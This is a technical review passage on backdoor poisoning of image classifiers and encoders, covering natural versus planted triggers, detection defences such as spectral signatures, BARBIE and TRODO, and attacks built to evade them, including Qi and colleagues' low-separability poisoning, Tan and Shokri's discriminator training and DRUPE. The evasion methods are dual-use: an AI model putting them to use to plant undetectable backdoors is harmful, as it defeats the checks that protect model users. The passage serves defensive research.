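Could a defender do without trusted data and find the poison by its strangeness alone? Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that this is impossible in general. They discuss poisoned samples in a training set, but the argument bears on single inputs as well. It goes roughly like this:

1. A feature is any yes-or-no property of an input, written as a function $\phi: \mathcal{X} \to \{0,1\}$. "Contains cat ears" is a feature, and so is "contains a yellow square". Every trigger is therefore a feature.
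2. Robust statistics has methods for finding samples that an adversary slipped into a dataset, but their guarantees depend on knowing something about the honest samples, for example that they are roughly Gaussian.
3. Nobody has a comparable description of how photographs are distributed.
4. Some natural features already do what triggers do.
5. So without further assumptions, nothing separates a trigger from a natural feature, and any defence that works must be assuming something about the data or the attack.

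They support the fourth step with three cases. In the first, they pasted computer-generated hats onto cat pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and left the labels unchanged. The trained models were then more likely to predict "cat" when a hat appeared in a picture of something else. A cat in a hat is a plausible picture with a correct label, so a detector seems to have little reason to flag it. In the second, adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet model, trained on data nobody tampered with, predict "tennis ball". The third comes from earlier work on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, where adding antlers to other images makes models more likely to predict "deer".

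The tennis ball is the weakest of the three examples. ImageNet allows only one label per picture, so "tennis ball" isn't clearly a wrong answer for a picture that contains one. The hat is a better example because someone planted the association.

Khaddaj and colleagues then sort existing defences by what they assume:

| Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Poisoned and clean samples form separate clusters in the model's representations (latent separability) | An attacker who knows about the defence can design the attack so that they don't |
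| The trigger has a certain form, such as a small size | The attacker uses a trigger of another form, such as a hat |
| Training on poisoned samples doesn't improve accuracy on clean ones | The attacker leaves the labels correct, so the poisoned samples can still teach something true |
| Features shared by many training samples are enough for good accuracy | Many useful features occur in only a few samples, so ignoring rare features costs accuracy |

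The last assumption supports guarantees. If the features that matter all appear in more samples than the attacker can alter, a defender can combine many models trained on separate parts of the data and certify that no attack limited to that number of altered samples will succeed. In practice, the certificates cover only small numbers of poisoned samples if the model is to keep competitive accuracy.

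### How similar are natural and planted triggers?

The conclusion that a trigger "cannot be told from" a natural feature is about what is possible without assumptions. The evidence is mixed on whether the two look alike in practice.

*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* reports at least one natural backdoor in each of the 56 normally trained models it examined, and attributes them mainly to the composition of the training data. Some of the natural triggers were smaller than planted ones. *EX-RAY* (2021) shows a trigger from an untampered ImageNet model that makes the model output the label "junco", a small bird, and that resembles a junco's eyes and beak. It also reports that in one round of a competition to identify poisoned models, up to 40% of the 552 clean models had natural backdoors that were hard to distinguish from planted ones, which caused many false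 alarms.

That competition was part of TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* by Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), is more encouraging. Judging each team by its best entry, they found that at least half of the teams misjudged the same 4% to 14% of clean models in nine of the first twelve rounds, and 3% or less in the other three. The round that *EX-RAY* describes was among those three, with two of 72 clean models misjudged. The counts don't contradict each other, because they use different sets of models and different criteria, and a clean model can contain something like a trigger without most teams misjudging it.

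The misjudged models had often undergone more adversarial training, which is training on perturbed inputs to make a model harder to fool. This pattern didn't hold in every round, and Reese and colleagues don't treat it as a cause.

They also tested directly whether clean models have weaknesses as strong as a planted trigger. The models classified traffic signs, and the planted triggers were small polygons on the signs. For each model, clean or poisoned, they computed patches meant to cause a consistent misclassification, in three sizes and two positions. Patches large enough to act as the main sign in the picture worked well on both kinds of model, so the informative comparison used patches that covered 5% to 15% of the sign, as the real triggers did.

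Some of these small patches had an attack success rate above 80% on poisoned models. When a planted trigger applied to the attacked class, 73% of them sent images to the same label as that trigger, so the search had in effect found the backdoor again. After Reese and colleagues removed patches that shared a source or target label with a planted trigger, none of the remaining small patches exceeded 80% on any model, while the planted triggers worked nearly every time. They conclude that planted triggers are effectively a different kind of attack.

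This is good evidence that natural and planted triggers are not always alike in practice. It doesn't refute Khaddaj and colleagues, because the comparison relies on knowing the trigger's form and its near-perfect reliability, and they assume no such knowledge. A planted trigger that worked only 70% of the time might be much harder to distinguish from a natural one.

### What trusted clean data changes

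A defender with trusted clean images can use them to answer some questions about how photographs are distributed, without a formula for the distribution. If yellow squares never appear in clean traffic scenes, an input with one is atypical, and a sufficiently sensitive detector can flag it. The third step of the argument is therefore much weaker when the defender has such images.

A hat trigger is different because clean data contain hats, so a hat in an input is no reason for suspicion. The link between hats and the label "cat" is abnormal, but it can't be seen in the input alone. A defender with trusted labeled images can expose the link by training a second model on them and comparing its predictions with the suspect model's. For a dog in a hat, the clean model should predict "dog" and the poisoned one "cat". If a tennis ball is added to a picture, both may predict "tennis ball", so there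 is no disagreement to flag. Trusted labels therefore let the defender distinguish planted features from natural ones, which isn't possible with only the suspect data.

The comparison has two drawbacks. Two models that are each 90% accurate can disagree on up to 20% of inputs without any attack. A defender with enough clean data to train a good second model could also use that model instead.

A small clean sample can also miss features that are rare but normal. If one clean image in 1,000 contains a hat, a set of 500 trusted images has a 61% chance of containing no hats ($0.999^{500} \approx 0.61$), and a detector fitted on it may treat every hat as unusual. It would then flag clean images with hats as well as the triggered inputs.

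More clean data would fix the problem with the hats, but it isn't a general solution. Pichler and colleagues prove a limit on detectors that must work for every sufficiently different pair of clean and poisoned distributions. The limit doesn't depend on the number of trusted samples, so it applies even if the defender knows $P_0$ exactly, because the detector must still work for whatever $P_b$ the attacker chooses. The easy exception is a trigger that clean images never contain, since the defender can then flag any input that has zero probability under $P_0$.

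An attacker may be able to avoid that exception by using ordinary objects as triggers. In *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022) built backdoors from unaltered photographs. They searched ImageNet and Open Images, two large photo collections, for objects that often appear with many others. They linked the kinds of objects that share photographs into a network and looked for the most central ones, which included jeans, a chainlink fence and a doormat. For the jeans backdoor, they took photographs of skateboards, guitars, motorcycles and other things, and gave the attacker's label to those that also showed jeans.

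On Open Images, the resulting models had an average attack success rate of 68%. Their accuracy on images without the trigger was 72%, compared with 79% for models without a backdoor. These backdoors are weak compared with those that use stickers or squares as triggers, and they used a poison rate of 20%. But four defences did badly against them. NeuralCleanse, the trigger search described earlier, identified the attacker's label in 16% of the models. STRIP found 4% of the poisoned images, and a method that looks for clusters in the representations found about 10%. Spectral signatures, which looks for outliers in the representations, found 65%, but removing the images it flagged and retraining lowered the attack's success by only 4% on average.

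The jeans example also shows that the word "clean" is ambiguous. Wenger and colleagues chose clean training images that showed each object without the trigger. A skateboard next to a pair of jeans is unusual compared with those images alone, but ordinary compared with Open Images as a whole. A defender who collects photographs independently will probably get a reference set closer to Open Images, and a detector that looks only at the image will then have nothing unusual to detect.

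### The strongest feature in the data

If some assumption is unavoidable, it should ideally be one that an attacker can't break without weakening the attack. Khaddaj and colleagues propose assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set, and define strength by what happens when the model sees more examples.

Let $f(z;S')$ be the margin by which a model trained on dataset $S'$ prefers the given label of example $z$ to any other label. For a poisoned example, the given label is the attacker's. Let $g_\phi(k)$ be the average margin on examples with feature $\phi$ when the training set contains exactly $k$ examples with that feature, not counting $z$ itself. The strength of the feature is the gain from one more example:

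$$s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1) - g_\phi(k).$$

A model trained without poisoned examples should not give the attacker's label, so $g_\phi(0)$ is low. For the attack to work, $g_\phi(p)$ must be high when all $p$ poisoned examples are present. The margin must therefore rise between the two. If it goes from $-4$ to $+6$ over 500 examples, the average strength is 0.02 per example.

The formal assumption is that, at a particular point on this curve, the trigger is stronger than every other feature with the same number of examples by at least some $\delta > 0$. If another feature were stronger, they argue, it would make a better trigger, and a defence would have no reason to single out the attacker's.

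To measure strength without knowing the trigger, they train many models on random subsets of the data and estimate how much each training image raises or lowers the margin on every other image. Poisoned images should strongly raise one another's margins, so they look for the group of images with the largest such effect. Finding this group is computationally hard, so they use an approximate search from many random starting points.

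They prove that the exact version of the search returns precisely the poisoned images if

$$\delta > 2pC\,\varepsilon^{1/2} n^{1/4},$$

where $n$ is the size of the training set, $\varepsilon$ bounds the error of the estimates and $C$ is a constant. This is demanding. With 750 poisoned images among 50,000, the factor multiplying $C\varepsilon^{1/2}$ is about 22,000, so the estimates would have to be extremely accurate for the guarantee to apply.

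The experiments used CIFAR-10 and eight attack settings, with poison rates from 1.5% to 10%. Four settings changed the labels of poisoned images, and the other four left them correct. For each setting, Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 small networks, usually on random halves of the data, which took about a day on 16 GPUs. They first checked the assumption using knowledge of which images were poisoned. In seven of the eight settings, the estimated strength of the trigger separated poisoned from clean images with an AUROC of at least 0.97.

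In the remaining setting, with a poison rate of 5%, the AUROC was only 0.61. Half of the data still contained about 1,250 poisoned images, enough for the model to learn the trigger so thoroughly that one more made no difference and the strength was essentially zero. With subsets of 30%, the AUROC rose to 0.99. So a very successful attack can violate the assumption at the subset size the defender happens to use, and the defender wouldn't normally know the right size in advance.

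The full method, which uses no information about which images are poisoned, had AUROCs between 0.74 and 0.96. The researchers removed the 10% of images with the highest scores (20% in the difficult setting) and retrained. Attack success rates, which had ranged from 16% to 99%, fell to between 0.8% and 3.6%. Accuracy on clean images fell by roughly 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. An earlier defence called Inverse Self-Paced Learning did slightly better in six of the settings, but left success rates of 10% and 26% in the other two.

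Removing 10% of the data discards 5,000 images, and when 750 images are poisoned, at least 4,250 of those discarded are clean. The procedure would also discard 5,000 images from an unpoisoned dataset, since every dataset has some strongest feature. It also needs the training set, so someone who has only the finished model and a single input to judge can't use it directly.

### Images from outside every class

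*Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Mirzaei, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) tested trained models on images that belong to none of their classes, including random noise. When triggers from several attacks were pasted onto these images, the poisoned models became much more confident in their answers than a clean model did. Of the cases in the opening table, this is the one where the comparisons differ most. Noise with a trigger resembles neither the clean data nor the training mixture as a whole, but the poisoned model scores it as a member of one of its classes.

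Their method, TRODO, turns this into a test for poisoned models that doesn't require the trigger. It starts with a set of outside images $D$. If the defender has some clean training images, TRODO makes outsiders from them by distorting, rotating, and cutting and pasting them until they no longer show proper members of a class. Otherwise it uses distorted images from another dataset. It then perturbs each image $x$ slightly into $x^*$, choosing the change that most increases the model's confidence $c_f$, and averages the gain:

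$$S(f) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\big[c_f(x^*) - c_f(x)\big].$$

TRODO uses a separate, clean model to set the maximum size of the perturbation. With ten classes, the expected confidence on an image from outside those classes is about 0.1, and TRODO allows just enough perturbation to raise the clean model's average to 0.5, a gain of 0.4. A poisoned model should gain more, because the perturbation can push images into regions that the backdoor has linked to a class. TRODO reports a model as poisoned if its gain exceeds a threshold, which is also set with the clean model.

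Mirzaei and colleagues tested TRODO on five image datasets, each with 160 clean models and 160 poisoned ones (20 for each of eight attacks). When the trigger sent every input to one label, TRODO classified 90.7% of the models correctly with access to clean data and 79.4% without. The best earlier method scored 79.3%. When the trigger's target depended on the original class, TRODO scored 87.5% with clean data and 79.2% without. The poison rate made little difference in the range they tried, with accuracy of 88.8% at a 1% rate and 90.7% at 10%.

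The choice of outsiders mattered more. For models trained on handwritten digits, small pictures of clothing gave 94.6% accuracy and ordinary photographs gave 70.9%. For models trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, clothing gave 78.7% and other photographs gave 96.8%. Outsiders that look somewhat like the training data seem to work best, perhaps because they lie closer to the decision boundary. An attacker who knows about TRODO can train the model to keep the gain small. In the worst case for models with standard training, this lowered average accuracy from 87.5% to 75.9%.

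The experiment with real triggers is the most direct evidence about triggered inputs. It supports the fairly narrow claim that a trigger can make a poisoned model confident about an image far from its clean training data. A detector that accepts high-confidence inputs would therefore accept many triggered ones. The experiment doesn't show that the representations of triggered inputs match those of clean class members, because TRODO uses only the final probabilities.

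The scanning results are more indirect evidence. They use averages over many images to classify the model as clean or poisoned, so they don't show how well any score would work on a single input. The perturbation also may not resemble the planted trigger. Clean models also become more confident when an input is perturbed to raise their confidence, which is why TRODO needs a clean model for comparison.

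TRODO's weakest result is consistent with this. On the TrojAI round with traffic signs, where about half of the models were poisoned, it classified only 61.3% correctly. Reese and colleagues found that computed patches worked about equally well on clean and poisoned models in the same round, after excluding patches that had rediscovered a planted trigger. The connection is tentative because the two tests perturb different kinds of images. But if a search doesn't find the backdoor, a poisoned model's other weaknesses may look much like a clean model's.

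## Why simple triggers stand out inside a model and how a designed attack can remove the trace

Inputs with simple triggers often form their own cluster in a model's representations, even when the model confidently gives them the attacker's label. A detector that examines representations could therefore flag an input that a confidence check would accept.

### Two clusters in one class

In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) tested how widely this pattern holds by poisoning CIFAR-10 with six published attacks. The triggers included a small patch, a faint overlay and patterns that changed from image to image, and one attack left all the labels correct. Each attack used 150 images (0.3% of the training set) to teach the backdoor.

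They measured the separation inside the target class with the silhouette score. For each image, let $a$ be its mean distance from its own group (clean or poisoned) and $b$ its mean distance from the other group. The score is the average of

$$\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

over all images. A score near 0 means that the groups overlap, and a score near 1 means that they are compact and far apart. The six attacks scored between 0.26 and 0.47. Plots also showed separate clusters for three attacks with more elaborate triggers (reflections, slight warping and wave patterns), at a poison rate of 2%.

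Two defences from 2018 use these clusters to clean a training set. Both train a network on the suspect data, then examine the representations of one class at a time, usually in the second-to-last layer.

Spectral signatures, a method by Tran, Li and Madry, looks for the direction in which the representations vary most. Suppose that poisoned images make up a share $\varepsilon$ of the class, that their mean differs from the clean mean by $\Delta$, and that both groups have the same covariance $\Sigma$. The covariance of the whole class is then

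$$\Sigma + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,\Delta\Delta^{\top}.$$

With 150 poisoned images in a class of 5,150, $\varepsilon$ is about 2.9%. If each group has a variance of 1 in every direction and the means are 6 apart, the variance along the line between them is about $1 + 0.028 \times 36 \approx 2$, twice the variance in any other direction. The method finds this line, scores each image by how far out it lies along the line, and removes the images with the highest scores. If the means are only 1 apart, the variance along the line is 1.03, and natural variation within the class would easily hide such a small increase.

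Activation clustering, by Chen and colleagues, compresses each representation to 10 to 15 numbers. A standard algorithm then splits the class into two groups. The algorithm returns two groups even for a clean class, so the defender still has to check whether either group is poisoned. One option is to train a new network without one of the groups and see how it labels the images in that group. If its labels differ from their training labels, the images are probably poisoned.

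Some input detectors rely on the same separation. Beatrix, for example, computes statistics of the network's internal activations for each input and flags the input if the statistics deviate too much from those of clean images.

### Why the clusters form

Qi and colleagues offer two complementary explanations, both intuitions rather than proofs. One is that the trigger's signal has to be very strong, because it must outweigh everything else in the picture to move an image out of its true class. Clean images contain nothing like it.

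The small model with two features shows how representations can separate inputs that receive the same score. Let the representation be the pair $(x_1, 4x_2)$, whose two entries the last layer adds. A clean positive input has the representation $(1, 0)$, and a negative input with the trigger has $(-1, 2)$. Both score $+1$, but their representations are about 2.8 apart. The triggered input still has the $-1$ of its true class, along with a 2 that no clean input has.

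The other explanation is that the network learns a separate shortcut. Recognising a speed-limit sign by its number and recognising one by a yellow square are almost unrelated tasks. Ordinary training rewards correct labels, so it doesn't specifically push the network to represent the two kinds of image alike.

If either explanation is right, the clusters depend on how the network learns the trigger. An attacker who can change what it learns might be able to weaken them.

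### Weakening the clusters through the data

Qi and colleagues designed an attack to remove this trace that requires control over only a small part of the training data and none over the training itself. Some of the images that contain the trigger keep their true labels. The trigger alone then no longer predicts the attacker's label, so the network has to use the rest of the image as well. This should bring the representations of poisoned images closer to those of clean ones.

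The correctly labelled images also weaken the backdoor. To compensate, the attacker trains the network on weakened versions of the trigger and uses the full version only later. The attacker also varies the training triggers so that the poisoned images are less likely to cluster together inside the model.

The researchers tested one version with an overlay and one with patches. Each version altered less than 1% of the training images, including altered images with correct labels. The table compares them with the six earlier attacks on CIFAR-10. The later defences SCAn and SPECTRE use more refined statistics to look for the same kind of separation.

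| | Six earlier attacks | New overlay attack | New patch attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate without a defence | 89.0–99.9% | 76.5% | 97.5% |
| Accuracy on clean images | 91.5–92.1% | 91.6% | 91.5% |
| Silhouette score | 0.26–0.47 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Poisoned images found by spectral signatures | 53.8–98.0% | 13.3% | 10.0% |
| Found by activation clustering | 0–100% | 0% | 0% |
| Found by SCAn | 0–100% | 0% | 0% |
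| Found by SPECTRE | 96.4–100% | 6.9% | 0% |
| Attack success rate after cleaning with SPECTRE and retraining | 0.8–7.7% | 69.0% | 94.8% |

(The rows for images found exclude images with correct labels.) Even among the six earlier attacks, a visible cluster didn't guarantee detection. Activation clustering found none of the poisoned images in two of them. SPECTRE worked against all six but failed against both new attacks.

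The loss of clean accuracy was negligible, since an unpoisoned network scored 92.0%. The drop in attack success was larger for the overlay. Without any correctly labelled trigger images, the overlay attack succeeded 89.0% of the time, and SPECTRE found 67.3% of the poisoned images. With the largest number of correctly labelled trigger images tested, SPECTRE found none of the poisoned images, but the attack's success rate fell to 56.5%.

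The attack also needs the right number of poisoned images. With 50 mislabelled images, the overlay worked only 18.1% of the time. With 1,000, both versions became much easier to detect, presumably because the trigger was so common that the network learned a strong signal for it anyway.

Results on other data and networks were less one-sided. On the traffic signs of GTSRB, spectral signatures found 43.0% of the poisoned images in the overlay attack and 74.4% in the patch attack, but also discarded 18% and 25% of the clean images. With VGG-16, a larger network, it found 59.3% and 53.3% respectively on CIFAR-10 while discarding about 4% of the clean images. The poisoned and clean images were also still partly separated. Qi and colleagues could see a difference when they fitted a boundary using labels that marked which images were poisoned, though a defender would have to find it without those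 labels.

### When the trigger in use is not the one from training

Hiding poisoned images in a training set doesn't necessarily hide triggered inputs later, especially if the later trigger is stronger. Against Qi and colleagues' patch attack, STRIP, the image-blending test described earlier, found only 21.3% of the poisoned training images. But when used as an input detector with a 10% false positive rate, it caught 99.0% of the inputs with the full trigger.

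The attacker can respond by sending a weaker trigger. Qi and colleagues tried three weaker versions:

| Trigger in use | Attack success rate | Triggered inputs caught by STRIP |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 97.5% | 99.0% |
| Weaker version 1 | 86.5% | 70.0% |
| Weaker version 2 | 59.7% | 35.0% |
| Weaker version 3 | 25.6% | 5.3% |

A trigger that is harder to detect is also less reliable, at least for this attack and this detector.

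In *Lilith*, Feng, Su and colleagues (2026) asked whether training a network on one trigger can prepare it for a set of triggers it has never seen. Their attacker also controls only some of the training data and designs the triggers on a substitute network.

Their analysis depends on where the triggered inputs land in the victim's representations. Take the average representation of inputs with the training trigger, and suppose that the target label's score leads every other score there by $\gamma$. If no score can change by more than $L$ per unit of distance, the lead shrinks by at most $2L$ per unit. An input with a new trigger will therefore still receive the target label if its distance $\rho$ from that average satisfies

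$$\rho < \frac{\gamma}{2L}.$$

With a lead of 6 and $L = 1$, any representation within 3 units is close enough. The new trigger doesn't have to look like the old one to a person, as long as the network represents inputs with either trigger similarly. This condition is sufficient, but attackers can't check it directly because they don't know the victim's network.

At a poison rate of 1%, the unseen triggers succeeded 92.9% to 99.9% of the time across 25 combinations of dataset and network. Their success rate was at most 3.5 percentage points below that of the training trigger. Clean accuracy fell by 0.4 to 4.5 points, a noticeable loss in some cases.

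The network's vulnerability did not extend to arbitrary patterns. On CIFAR-10, unseen triggers worked 97.1% of the time when a generator had learned to align their representations with that of the original trigger. Random variations from the same restricted set worked 75.0% of the time on average, and variations from outside that set worked about 10% of the time, which is chance level with ten classes.

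A defender who finds and blocks one trigger still has a problem, since related triggers may continue to work. Three input detectors that Feng and colleagues tried, including Beatrix, had accuracy near chance. Defences that altered the network's representations generally weakened the attack more than those that cleaned up each input, but they often reduced accuracy more too. That result is plausible if the triggers share an effect inside the network but have little in common as images.

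### Attackers who control the training

An attacker who trains the network can make inseparability part of the training objective, which is a form of co-design. Tan and Shokri (2019), in *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning*, added a second network, called a discriminator, which tries to tell from a representation whether the input contained the trigger. The classifier minimises

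$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} - \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{disc}},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}$ measures its labelling errors, including failures to give the attacker's label to triggered inputs, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{disc}}$ measures the discriminator's errors. The weight $\lambda$ sets the importance of fooling the discriminator. In the two-feature model, a perfect solution would be to compute the sum $x_1 + 4x_2$ one layer earlier. The clean positive and the triggered negative would then both have the representation 1, and no later layer could separate them.

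Tan and Shokri tested this with a small white square in 5% of the training images, using two datasets and two kinds of network. After ordinary training on the poisoned data, activation clustering separated poisoned from clean images almost perfectly, scoring 0.979 to 0.998 on a scale where 1 is a perfect split and 0 is random. After training with the discriminator, its scores ranged from almost zero to 0.642. Filtering with spectral signatures left at most 2.4% of the poisoned images in the data after ordinary training, but 46.9% to 68.5% after training with the discriminator. When networks were retrained on the remaining data, the attack success rate was at most 1.5% in the ordinary case and at least 89.9% in the discriminator case.

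In this experiment the clusters disappeared from the attacker's network, although ordinary training on the same images had produced nearly perfect clusters. A defender could therefore train a new network on those images and look for the clusters there, but only if they have the images and not just the finished model.

Later attacks target encoders, networks that turn an image into a representation without assigning a label. Self-supervised learning trains an encoder on unlabelled images, and other people then build small classifiers on top of it. *Distribution Preserving Backdoor Attack in Self-supervised Learning* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that earlier backdoors in encoders were easy to see. With one called BadEncoder, the distance between the representations of clean and triggered images was 14 times that between two random sets of clean images. The triggered images were also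 extremely similar to one another.

Their own attack, DRUPE, adds terms to the training objective that move triggered images closer to the clean distribution and spread them out within it. They compared it with BadEncoder and with a version of Tan and Shokri's method adapted to encoders. The table gives results for encoders trained on CIFAR-10. DECREE, a model scanner, searches for a small pattern that makes the representations of many different images alike.

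| | BadEncoder | Tan and Shokri's method, adapted | DRUPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate on traffic signs | 99.3% | 94.9% | 97.2% |
| Accuracy on clean traffic signs | 81.0% | 77.6% | 80.4% |
| Distance from clean data, relative to its spread | 12.95 | 2.67 | 0.92 |
| Average similarity among triggered images (maximum 1) | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.34 |
| Triggered inputs flagged by Beatrix | 987 of 1,000 | 0 of 1,000 | 80 of 1,000 |
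| Poisoned encoders flagged by DECREE | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Beatrix also flagged about 50 of 1,000 clean inputs in each case, so it was hardly better than chance against DRUPE. The middle column shows that an attack can remove one trace but leave another. The discriminator brought triggered images close enough to clean data to evade Beatrix, but the triggered images remained so similar to one another that DECREE identified every poisoned encoder.

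DRUPE performs almost as well as BadEncoder. Across nine pairs of datasets, its average success rate was 97.7%, compared with 99.0% for BadEncoder, and its clean accuracy was 80.5%, compared with 81.3%. The attacker must control the encoder's training and have a few images of the target class. In one test, the success rate fell from 96.7% to 48.6% when the user retrained the whole network instead of only the classifier on top.

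Looking ordinary can also make a trigger ineffective. Tao and colleagues cite earlier work in which more complex triggers, such as image filters and warping, succeeded only about 10% of the time on encoders. This is probably because self-supervised training typically makes an encoder insensitive to routine alterations such as crops and colour changes, so a trigger that resembles one may have little effect. *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning* (2024) therefore includes a term in its objective for the difference between triggered images and routinely altered ones.

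### Measuring influence instead of distance

Defenders have replied that the attacks hide only one kind of separation. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *BARBIE*, argue that a trigger must still have an unusual influence on the output, even if the representations of triggered inputs lie close to clean ones. They measure influence by mixing two representations. If $v_b$ leads to label $b$ and $v_k$ to label $k$, the relative competition score is the smallest share $\beta$ of $v_k$ that changes the answer to $k$:

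$$\min \beta \quad \text{such that} \quad f_c\big((1-\beta)v_b + \beta v_k\big) = k,$$

where $f_c$ is the later part of the network. A high score means that $v_b$ dominates.

In the two-feature model, mixing a clean positive (score $+1$) with a clean negative (score $-1$) changes the answer at $\beta = 0.5$. If a stronger trigger gives a negative input a score of $+3$, the answer changes only at $\beta = 0.75$. But with a trigger that produces a score of exactly $+1$, the answer also changes at $\beta = 0.5$, so an attacker could in principle imitate a clean input on this measure too.

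Such imitation seems harder in real networks. In an initial test, Zhang and colleagues found average scores of 0.44 and 0.52 in a benign model. With a simple patch trigger, the average for the target class was 0.65. With Qi and colleagues' patch attack, it was 0.35, which is abnormally low. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the latter attack's representations, which they say work only in particular combinations and are easily overridden when mixed with others.

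BARBIE, the resulting method, needs no images. It searches for representations that the network assigns strongly to each label, computes the competition scores, and flags the model if the scores fall outside the range for known benign models. It detected 99.6% to 100% of models poisoned with Qi and colleagues' two attacks on four datasets, with false positive rates between 0.3% and 3.7%. Against DRUPE, it detected only 74.4% and 86.0% of models in two settings, with a false positive rate of about 6%.

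These are strong results against attacks that aim to hide distance. Zhang and colleagues designed two adaptive attacks, one that made clean and triggered representations similar and one that scattered the triggered ones. BARBIE detected at least 99.7% of the resulting models, but neither attack trained against the competition score, which would be the more direct test. BARBIE also used about 60 benign models per dataset to set its limits.

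Other recent defences still look for separation, but in different places. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Separability, Stronger Defense*, return to looking for suspicious samples before training. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) directs model scanners towards features unrelated to a class's normal ones, where a trigger's features are more likely to lie. *TED++* (2025) extends a method that follows each input's representation from layer to layer, so an attack that hides its trace in only one layer may still be detected.

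*DEFUSE* (2026) screens an encoder's inputs one at a time, using tools the attacker hasn't tampered with. It generates an image from the encoder's representation and checks whether it matches the original input in meaning. If a poisoned encoder represents an image of a dog with a trigger added as a truck, the generated image should look more like a truck than a dog. Moving that representation closer to those of real trucks, as DRUPE does, might make the mismatch easier to see.

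Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, look for traces in the weights of the last layer. They write the representation of a triggered input as $f(x) + \delta$, where $\delta$ is the trigger's effect. For the target label $t$ to beat another label $j$ by a margin $m$, the last layer's weights $w$ and constants $b$ must satisfy

$$(w_t - w_j)^{\top} f(x) + (w_t - w_j)^{\top}\delta + (b_t - b_j) \ge m.$$

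If the first term is strongly negative because the image clearly belongs to class $j$, the other two must offset it. A large $\delta$ can do so and tends to produce a separate cluster. If $\delta$ is small, training may have to adjust the weights or constants instead, which can leave a trace in them. Their scanner detected 97.2% of more than 5,000 poisoned models, with a false positive rate of 0.95%. Like BARBIE, it tests models rather than inputs.

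Yu and colleagues also found that clusters can be missing even when the attack wasn't designed to remove them. One overlay attack produced separate clusters in ResNet18, but in GoogLeNet, another image network trained on the same dataset, the poisoned and clean images overlapped. Training on a trigger therefore commonly separates poisoned images from clean ones, but a backdoor can work without that separation.

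## Natural change as a source of false alarms and as a trigger

Even if triggered inputs leave a trace inside the model, a detector has to find them among many more benign inputs. Natural shift can make some benign inputs look just as unusual. How much this matters depends largely on how rare attacks are.

### Ten triggered inputs in 100,000

Suppose that 10 of every 100,000 inputs contain a trigger and that a detector catches 95% of them, or 9.5 on average. With a false positive rate of 1%, it also flags about 1,000 of the 99,990 benign inputs. The share of alarms that are real is

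$$\frac{9.5}{9.5 + 999.9} \approx 0.9\%.$$

If fog or a new camera raises the false positive rate to 5%, the detector catches as many attacks as before but produces about 5,000 false alarms, and only 0.2% of alarms are real. Someone who checks the alarms by hand then goes through about 530 for each triggered input, instead of 106. For half of the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.0095%, or one in 10,500 benign inputs. Qi and colleagues tested STRIP as an input detector at a false positive rate of 10%.

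The same error rates can be acceptable when attacks are common. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) simulated an inbox in which 2% of emails were malicious. One filter raised 58 false alarms per 10,000 emails, and 78% of its alarms were real. If only one email in 10,000 were malicious, fewer than 2% of the filter's alarms would be real.

### Setting a threshold from held-out samples

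Conformal calibration is a way to choose a threshold so that an error rate stays below a target $\alpha$. To limit false alarms, the defender computes the scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$ of $n$ held-out benign samples and gives each new input $x$ the p-value

$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \ge s(x)\}}{n+1}.$$

The detector flags $x$ if $p(x) \le \alpha$. With 99 held-out samples and a target false-alarm rate of 1%, it flags only inputs that score higher than all 99. If a new benign input comes from the same source as the held-out samples, it is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks (ignoring ties), so it has a 1% chance of ranking first. This holds for any score that the defender fixes beforehand, so a detector with a bad score misses more attacks but doesn't raise more false alarms.

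The argument requires the samples to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling the held-out samples and the new input would not change their joint probability. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. If the held-out images come from clear days and the new image comes from a foggy one, exchangeability fails because the foggy image is more likely to have the highest score.

Suppose that benign scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A threshold of 2.33 gives a false positive rate of 1%. If triggered inputs have a mean of 3.97 and the same spread, the detector catches 95% of them. If fog then adds 0.7 to every score, triggered or not, the false positive rate rises to 5.2%. The AUROC stays at 0.998 because the gap between the two groups hasn't changed, so a test that reported only the AUROC would not show the increase in false positives.

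Bista and colleagues note a weaker bound for this situation. The false positive rate is at most $\alpha + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the total variation distance between the old and new benign distributions (the largest difference between the probabilities of any event under the two). In the example $\varepsilon$ is about 0.27, so the bound is 28%, far above the actual rate of 5.2%. The defender would also need to know the new distribution to calculate the bound. When Bista and colleagues tested legitimate email from a new source, the false positive rate was 2.1% against a target of 1%.

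Statistical tests can detect a change in the data without showing whether it causes a problem. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) uses conformal calibration to produce sets of likely answers for business data from before and after the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Two standard tests detected a shift in every task, including those where the calibration held up well, so they couldn't identify the tasks where it failed badly.

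The obvious remedy is to recalibrate on recent inputs, if the defender can confirm that they are benign. In *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026) propose using the classifier's own predictions as a partial substitute for labels when new data have none. This reduces the loss of coverage but produces larger sets of possible answers. It also seems risky for a model that might be poisoned, since an attacker may control some of the predictions.

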